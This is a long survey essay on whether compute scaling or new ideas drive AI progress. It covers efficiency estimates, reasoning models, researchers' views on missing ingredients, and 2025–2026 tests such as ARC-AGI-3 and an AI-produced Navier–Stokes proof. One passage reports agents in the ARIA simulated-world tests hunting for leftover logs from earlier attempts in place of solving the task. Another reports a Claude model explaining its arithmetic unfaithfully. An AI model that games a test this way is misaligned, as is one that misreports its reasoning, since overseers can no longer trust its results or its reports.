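L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year, while a and b measure how fast methods improve. The formula omits the unavoidable loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. If the fit shows that one year shrinks the first term as much as doubling the parameters would, then that year's new methods were worth a doubling of the network. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the gains for parameters and text gives the gain in compute.

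"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. That is a 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold fall each year, usually rounded to 3. At that rate, new methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, which is 58 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In a second calculation, scaling accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement.

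This calculation can't measure the kind of idea Deutsch has in mind. A new method has a gain of f if it needs only C/f of compute to match what the old method does with C. If no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, f is undefined. Deutsch thinks creativity is such a case. The percentages therefore describe progress on tests that old and new programs can both do to some extent.

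### Three times a year or sixty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at a wider range of abilities. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and assumed that a model's capability score S rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

S = k ln F + b

Better methods raise b. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained several sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

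Because k divides an exponent, small errors in k greatly change the estimated yearly factor. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20. With statistical error included, the estimate ranges from 1 to 50.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of compute's share of the progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That growth adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to the score each year, and methods add 0.30, so the split is nearly even. The share from methods is 45 per cent with the Llama 2 figures and about two thirds with the Llama 3.1 figures.

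The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each score, he drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

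The estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wastefully trained models had caused the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. He expected 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

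Catching up is easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal can be reached, and can train a small network on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger network's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger network. Part of MIRI's figure therefore measures how much compute is saved by copying an existing program, a saving Deutsch would have no trouble accepting.

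At the frontier, compute matters more than ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute grew close to 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers brought a 7.5-fold gain. It finds that better methods had their largest effects below the frontier. It also finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, so a good deal of know-how is not shared between companies.

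Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, guesses in the Epoch AI article that the true figure is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This puzzles him because a 10-fold yearly gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would make the newer design about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look much alike. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods save more compute when a developer has more of it.

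### Methods that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods by training small networks with and without them. Most methods reduced the compute needed by less than half. A network with all the tested improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for the methods they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

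Then they compared networks of different sizes. At one level of performance the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a higher level 29 times less. If the two curves continue to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that was typical of notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saves a factor of 352. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between parameters and text saves another 3.7, and everything else 2.6:

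352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two factors make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

A method of this kind appears to keep improving even when nobody changes it. By these figures, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is compute. Notable models' compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage grew about 1.6-fold a year (4.1^0.35), even in years without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

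The main weakness is that the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a curve across five powers of ten, because their LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as conclusively shown that methods have mostly helped at large scale, which is more than experiments this small can establish. But the direction of the effect agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 finding that LSTMs fell behind on longer passages.

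Data is the other half of Ho's explanation. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small networks with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think that careful selection of text may matter less for large ones, which can absorb more of whatever text they are given.

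| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models' scores on many tests | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest models to reach a given score | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Separate methods, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold |
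| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small networks with old and new methods and text | 1.6-fold |

Both sides can use Gundlach's result. Supporters of scaling can say that the field needed few new ideas after 2017, and that most of the measured gain came from applying one of them at ever larger sizes. Deutsch's side can reply that somebody had to invent the Transformer first. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute takes about four years to grow 352-fold. If the curves hold, developers without the Transformer would have reached the same performance about four years later, provided that they could pay for the compute. On this estimate, the Transformer was very valuable but sped up progress that would have happened anyway, whereas Deutsch's missing idea is supposed to make possible something that could not be achieved by waiting longer and spending more money.

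The data results fit the usual contrast between compute and ideas less well, because choosing better text is neither raw compute nor a conceptual breakthrough. They fit Deutsch's suspicion that much of the knowledge in these programs comes from the people who prepare them. But people often filter text by testing which text produces a better network, and a machine could take over that trial and error.

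### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If methods matter, somebody has to find them, and researchers use compute for that too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They combined research compute K and researchers' labour L in a standard economic formula for effective research effort:

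F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the weights are equal and labour increases a thousandfold while compute stays the same, research effort grows about 330-fold with σ = 2.58. With σ = 0.5 it doesn't quite double, because the researchers spend their time waiting for compute.

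Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model, and experiments that large became more expensive. When they counted experiments of that size instead of FLOP, σ was about zero, which implies that extra thinkers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

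Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and because Whitfill and Wu, for lack of data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate depends heavily on it, as they acknowledge.

Other evidence is divided too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that developers could have made half of 36 innovations behind two leading models with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with eight high-end chips. A University of Chicago team found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be right if the innovations that needed little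 compute contributed little of the gain. Gundlach's curves suggest how this could happen, since an idea that gives a 352-fold gain at full size may look like a modest improvement on a small machine, and researchers may drop it.

All these studies concern research that improves neural networks, so they have less bearing on Deutsch's view, which is that the missing idea will come from philosophy, which needs no chips. They are better evidence against the hope that a million copies of an AI researcher could make rapid progress on existing hardware, because that depends on σ being well above zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this scenario but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those shortages would prevent it.

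### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. It was given extra training to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o. Its score rose steadily with the compute used in the extra training and with the time it spent reasoning.

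DeepSeek published a method for training such a model in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program checks whether the final results are right. Each answer then receives a credit

credit = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

and training makes answers with positive credit more likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason. In DeepSeek's experiment its score on the same kind of exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it began to go back and check its own work.

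This training works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. In groups of sixteen answers, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce at least one right answer in 1.6 per cent of groups, while one that solves it once in ten attempts will do so in 81 per cent. Beren argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI says that reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2.

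Nobody could have predicted this advance from a scaling law. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study finds that a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model. Their test for a change of pace dated it to April 2024, some months before o1, but the test also gave false positives in 38 per cent of simulated cases. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models were equivalent to roughly a 10-fold reduction in the training compute needed on science and mathematics tests, though they use much more test-time compute. A network of 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 200-token answer, and fifty times as much if it writes 10,000 tokens of working.

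This new training idea gave developers two more ways to use compute. Its ingredients were old, several companies had working versions within months, and it became practical when networks reached a certain size. Supporters of scaling say ideas arrive this way. Deutsch's side can point out that the method needs problems whose answers a program can check, and that he had used dark matter as an example of a problem whose answer a program couldn't check.

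It is uncertain how long reinforcement learning will continue to drive progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth in this training for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that progress might slow at that point. In September 2026 Patel and Han still credited reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the previous two years.

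### Five researchers who think something is missing

Several leading machine-learning researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI, for reasons that don't depend on Popper's philosophy. Most of them use "AGI" as forecasters do, so their claims are easier to test than Deutsch's. The last column lists results that would be strong evidence against each view.

| Researcher | What is missing | Compute it would need | What would count against the view |
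|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world to plan with | A lot, for training on video; no total given | A language model steering a robot through unfamiliar homes |
| Richard Sutton | Continual learning from its own experience | As much as anyone can supply | Language models that keep learning on the job |
| Ilya Sutskever | Learning from few examples as reliably as people | Modest to discover; unknown to exploit | Larger models closing that gap with no new principle |
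| Andrej Karpathy | Several abilities, including lasting memory | Perhaps a billion parameters for the core | An AI employee as good as a person well before 2035 |
| Steven Byrnes | The learning method of the human brain | One gaming graphics card to run | Language models making major discoveries unaided |

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company based on his alternative approach. He wants a network to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, and to choose actions by predicting their results. In 2025 Meta trained a network of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide a robot arm to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

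LeCun argues that text contains too little information. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes). That is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, since people blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any visual input.

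His record on specific predictions is mixed. In January 2022 he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year or so. He has also argued that small errors must accumulate in long outputs. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a fatal mistake, a 5,000-token answer has a 0.999^5,000, or 0.7 per cent, chance of avoiding one. But reasoning models do better with longer reasoning because they can detect and correct mistakes, so most errors aren't fatal.

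Richard Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end, although many people cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of them. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and it has no goal in the world that could show it to be wrong. He wants a system that acts, sees the results and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Patel suggested starting from a language model and adding this kind of learning. Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge have usually become attached to it and lost to researchers who didn't start from it.

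Reasoning models partly fit Sutton's proposal, since they learn from rewards, but their developers choose the problems and stop the learning before release. The proposal needs at least one new method and would then use all the compute available. Sutton disagrees with Deutsch about animals. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, whereas Deutsch thinks a squirrel only carries out a program from its genes.

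Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the Toronto network of 2012, later led research at OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He said that models do very well on tests but then fix a programming error by introducing a second one, and fix the second by bringing back the first. He blames poor generalisation. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, and no existing network learns a comparable skill as reliably from so little practice. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

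He thinks a laboratory can find the missing principle without the largest computers, and he has good examples. The Toronto network needed two graphics cards, and the first Transformer was trained on eight. Gundlach's curves suggest, though, that a small laboratory might find the right idea and fail to see how good it is. Sutskever added soon after the interview that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Steady progress on tests therefore doesn't refute him, and he has not described the missing principle in enough detail for anyone to test it.

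Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that useful AGI was about a decade away. He listed several gaps, all of which he thought were difficult but solvable. For example, models don't retain what someone taught them the day before. He also criticised the way reasoning models learn, because training gives full credit to a long solution that reaches the right answer and so reinforces any wrong turns in it.

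Karpathy suspects that the part of a model that thinks could fit into about a billion parameters if it didn't have to memorise the internet. He still thinks compute matters, and expects progress to keep requiring better methods, more data and bigger networks together. As Ho and colleagues noted in 2024, he once rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun had published in 1989, and used modern methods to cut its errors by 60 per cent without making it bigger. Going much further would have taken more data and a bigger network. In March 2026 he reported that an AI agent, left for two days to tune a small language model, had found about 20 changes that together cut training time by 11 per cent. Of the five, he is closest to the scaling view, since none of the improvements he describes has to be a great discovery.

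Steven Byrnes's view is closest to Deutsch's. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he argued that progress in language models will level off and that AGI will come from a different, fairly simple learning method, something like the one in the human cortex. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry with nobody to imitate, using brains that had hardly changed. He guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it may take no more than 30 person-years of further work to surpass people in nearly every field, on hardware that many groups already own.

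Nothing in the recent history of neural networks supports the low figure for compute. The most valuable ideas of the past decade made large computers more useful and gave only a slight advantage on small ones. Byrnes bases his argument on the brain instead. By Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, the first 32 years of a person's life take only about three times as much computation as GPT-3's training did, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. Whitfill and Wu's data could not show whether researchers could find it without large experiments. Unlike Deutsch, Byrnes expects the answer to come from neuroscience and machine learning, and he works on AI safety now because he thinks there may be very little warning.

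## 2025–2026: tests of whether machines create new knowledge

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch said that nobody can examine a program for the quality that makes it an AGI. In 2025, he agreed that one particular achievement would convince him.

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin to collect an award. Mathias Döpfner, who runs the company, asked him about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. Döpfner then surprised Altman by bringing in Deutsch on a live link from Oxford, according to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*.

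Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 found a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum physics and which physicists have sought for about a century. The model could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it decided to work on that problem. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman added that the answer would still look like a language model's output. He asked whether this would convince Deutsch. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes".

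Headlines presented this as a benchmark, but Deutsch had agreed to something narrower. Altman's question included the story behind the theory as well as the theory itself, and the story matters to Deutsch. He says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that we know people are general intelligences by telling their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". If a physicist typed in the problem and GPT-8 returned the theory, the story of why anyone worked on the problem would belong to the physicist.

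His answer is consistent with his view that behaviour doesn't define a thinker, which he supports with the example of a brain in a vat. Behaviour can still be evidence of thinking, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection without defining it. But Deutsch did concede something, because he now accepts that a particular result could count against him, and he had left his opponents no such result before.

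Checking the story would be difficult. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. A fluent account of a discovery might be just as unreliable. People's accounts have the same weakness, and Einstein gave conflicting ones of how much the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light had influenced him. OpenAI could at least keep everything GPT-8 wrote while it worked, which would be a fuller record than historians have for Einstein.

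Physicists might also take decades to agree that GPT-8 was right, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong at about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts, nearly a million billion times the energy of collisions in the largest existing accelerator. Altman avoided this problem by assuming that the theory was correct. Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That objection matters for the forecasters' definition of AGI but not for Deutsch's.

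### The Einstein test

Judges could use a problem whose answer they already know, as long as the answer isn't in the machine's training data. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, from February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version from May in which the training data stops before 1905 and the system has to derive special relativity. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

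Hassabis's reasons are close to Deutsch's. *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (Observer, 2026) reports that he expects AGI to show "true creativity", which includes finding the right questions and hypotheses as well as settling other people's conjectures. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he means forming a new concept that doesn't merely extrapolate from what people know. But Hassabis is sure that large networks will be a key part of an AGI. He told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that he is unsure only whether they will be the whole of it.

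The judges would have to look at more than the predictions. Mercury's closest point to the sun moves round by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers knew this by the 1880s. In general relativity the extra angle per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where M is the sun's mass, a is half the long axis of Mercury's orbit and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. This comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and over 415 orbits a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds.

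In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall got the same answer by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. An exponent of 2 + δ turns a nearly circular orbit by πδ radians per revolution, which for Hall's value is again 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Hall chose that exponent only because it fitted Mercury, and the moon's motion later ruled it out. A system trained on old astronomy might well find Hall's formula, and a judge who checked it only against Mercury would mark it correct.

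Text from before the cutoff date also contains part of the answer. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that someone falling freely feels no gravity, which he later built into general relativity. Hendrik Lorentz published the main equations of special relativity in 1904, and Einstein's achievement was largely to explain what they meant. A model that produced those equations from text available in 1904 might therefore only be repeating Lorentz.

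The writer Ian Leslie discusses a related argument by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy, that many breakthroughs made little sense given the available data. Scientists relied on other convictions to decide where to look. Johannes Kepler had a mystical belief in the importance of the sun, and Michael Faraday thought that an orderly Creator would have unified the forces of nature. Popper would have accepted this, since he didn't care where a guess came from. It isn't an obvious problem for a language model either, because old books are full of theology and metaphysics as well as measurements. The model would still have to pursue one of those beliefs against the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with training to predict what most people write.

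### A model that stops at 1900

A hobbyist named Hla has run a small version of the experiment. AI Productivity reports that he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter network on about 22 billion tokens published before 1900, from book collections, the British Library and American newspapers. He filtered out references to Einstein, quantum mechanics and other later physics. He then trained it further on about 2,600 physics texts by writers such as Newton and Maxwell, and on 53,000 question-and-answer pairs that taught it to follow instructions. Finally, he gave it the experimental observations that had led physicists to the new theories. Mentat quotes Hla's verdict that the model was doing "sophisticated plausibility matching".

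This failure is weak evidence of what a larger network would do. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, the main training took 6 × 3.3 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of GPT-3's. GPT-3 itself was poor at physics, so there was little reason to expect a much smaller model to do well.

The shortage of old text limits how far anyone can enlarge the experiment. If libraries could supply 200 billion usable tokens from before 1911, that would be enough to train a network of 10 billion parameters, at the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The training run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, only a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's. Supporters of scaling can therefore blame any failure on the lack of text. Their opponents can point out that Einstein needed far less of it. He published special relativity at 26, and someone who read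 for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through fewer than a billion words in twenty years.

A success would be hard to interpret too. Old collections contain misdated books and modern prefaces, and a filter for Einstein's name won't catch every later idea. The experimenter also helps the model by choosing which observations to show it. In 1900 physicists had thousands of unexplained measurements, and much of their work was noticing which few mattered.

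Other tests use large modern models and try to hide the answers in different ways. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms, so that a model has less to recognise. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts agents (models that can act using software tools) into simulated worlds whose rules they must discover by experiment. In early runs, some agents looked for old logs and other files left by previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

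Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers could test a model on a recent discovery it shouldn't know about yet, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Testers could then use the largest models, trained on nearly everything people have written up to last year. But they would have to wait for somebody to make a suitable discovery, and discoveries like relativity are rare.

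### Chollet's games

François Chollet, a French software engineer, approaches the problem from the side of learning. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with practice or build it in. AlphaZero played 44 million training games to master chess, far more than any grandmaster could play in a lifetime. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula amounts to

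intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty increases the more a task differs from anything the system has met. By this definition, intelligence comes in degrees, whereas Deutsch thinks a program is either creative or not.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player must find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

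The best score by a leading model at the release was 0.50 per cent, according to figures the foundation revised in April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, decides how much of the history it sees and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that let OpenAI's own features manage what the model kept in view. Because the same model got both scores, the 37-point difference does not measure progress over time. The 62.7 per cent score is the one to compare with the 0.50 per cent in March.

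If OpenAI's features contain nothing specific to such games, the gap means that Astra could work out the rules but lost track of them under the standard harness. It would be hard for Deutsch to hold this memory problem against the model, since he argues that people with too little memory can use pencil and paper. If the features embody what OpenAI's engineers know about playing unfamiliar games, the engineers deserve some of the credit. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

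ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to what Popper described. The player has to guess the rules and the aim, try out those guesses and drop the ones that fail. But the designers chose rules and aims that a player can find within a short game, and they know the answers in advance. Deutsch could say that Astra was only running a program, as he said of the cat that opened a door. He would then need to explain why a child who works out the same game isn't also only running a program. The ARC Prize Foundation said that it was not claiming Astra is an AGI.

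### Problems that people had left open

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Many unsolved problems in mathematics come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. In January 2026 OpenAI and the company Harmonic said their systems had solved one. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians found the result similar to earlier human work and doubted that the approach was new.

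A result in May was harder to dismiss. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an unreleased model the company was evaluating disproved the conjecture, and that the disproof has already inspired other work. If the company's account of its own result is right, mathematicians found an idea in the disproof that they could use elsewhere, which is one of the things Deutsch looks for in an explanation.

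The same announcement presents ten more results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists their fields as including high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and the mathematics behind encryption. OpenAI chose problems on which the main result had not improved for at least ten years, and put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, remarked that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without success.

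Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set does give the number of failures. It contains 68 open problems, all posed by people, with a fixed budget, and AI solved 2 of them, or 3 per cent. With so few successes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. If a laboratory spent $2,000 on each problem and solved 3 per cent of them, each solution would cost about $68,000 including the failed attempts, which is still less than a year of a mathematician's salary in most rich countries. At that rate, a list of ten successes could come from several hundred attempts.

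### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a far more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density that doesn't compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the density), ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite somewhere after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

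A blowup is conceivable because a vortex spins faster when the flow stretches it, as a skater does when pulling in her arms, and faster spin can cause more stretching. If the spin s grew at a rate equal to s², it would follow

s(t) = s₀ / (1 − s₀t)

and become infinite at t = 1/s₀. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out differences in speed. The question was whether stretching can ever win, and OpenAI's answer was yes. Smithsonian Magazine describes its example as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti.

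OpenAI set about 100 agents to work on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and they took roughly 50 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and had a proof after 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

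If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, an assumption made only for a rough estimate, writing those 130 billion tokens took 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹¹, or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute used to train GPT-3, not counting what the agents used to read each other's messages. A mathematician who thought aloud at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 5,000 years to produce as many words. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an interview from late October, Altman explains why test-time compute makes such large groups of agents possible.

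OpenAI chose the problem for the agents. It says it used a model much more capable than Astra and wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to 1 September. By then, according to International Business Times, OpenAI had heard rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Altman's question in Berlin included why GPT-8 "decided to work on that". In this case, the true answer would be that OpenAI told the agents to, partly because of those rumours.

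The general method had also come from people. According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledged their priority on the Euler problem and said it had offered them a joint announcement. Even a rumour that an approach is working can help mathematicians a lot, because they can stop exploring the others. Martin Hairer, who holds a Fields Medal (one of the highest prizes in mathematics), said that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next.

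Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine reports that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though it still needed scrutiny. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people have to check that the statement in Lean matches the Clay problem. By late September, the mathematicians NPR interviewed for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct. The Clay Institute had not accepted it as of early September, and its rules require it to wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

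It is much less clear whether the proof explains anything. The manuscript is 166 pages long, and James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now "the paper doesn't teach us much". Mathematicians had hoped an answer would give them new tools for understanding turbulence.

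In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than 1,800 cases. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many disliked the proof because it gave them no feeling for why four colours suffice. Still, people had devised the proof's simple plan, and the computer only checked the cases. The 166 pages of the OpenAI proof may contain an idea that mathematicians would find illuminating, since a badly written paper can contain a good explanation. If mathematicians find it, Deutsch's critics will have a much stronger case than they have now.

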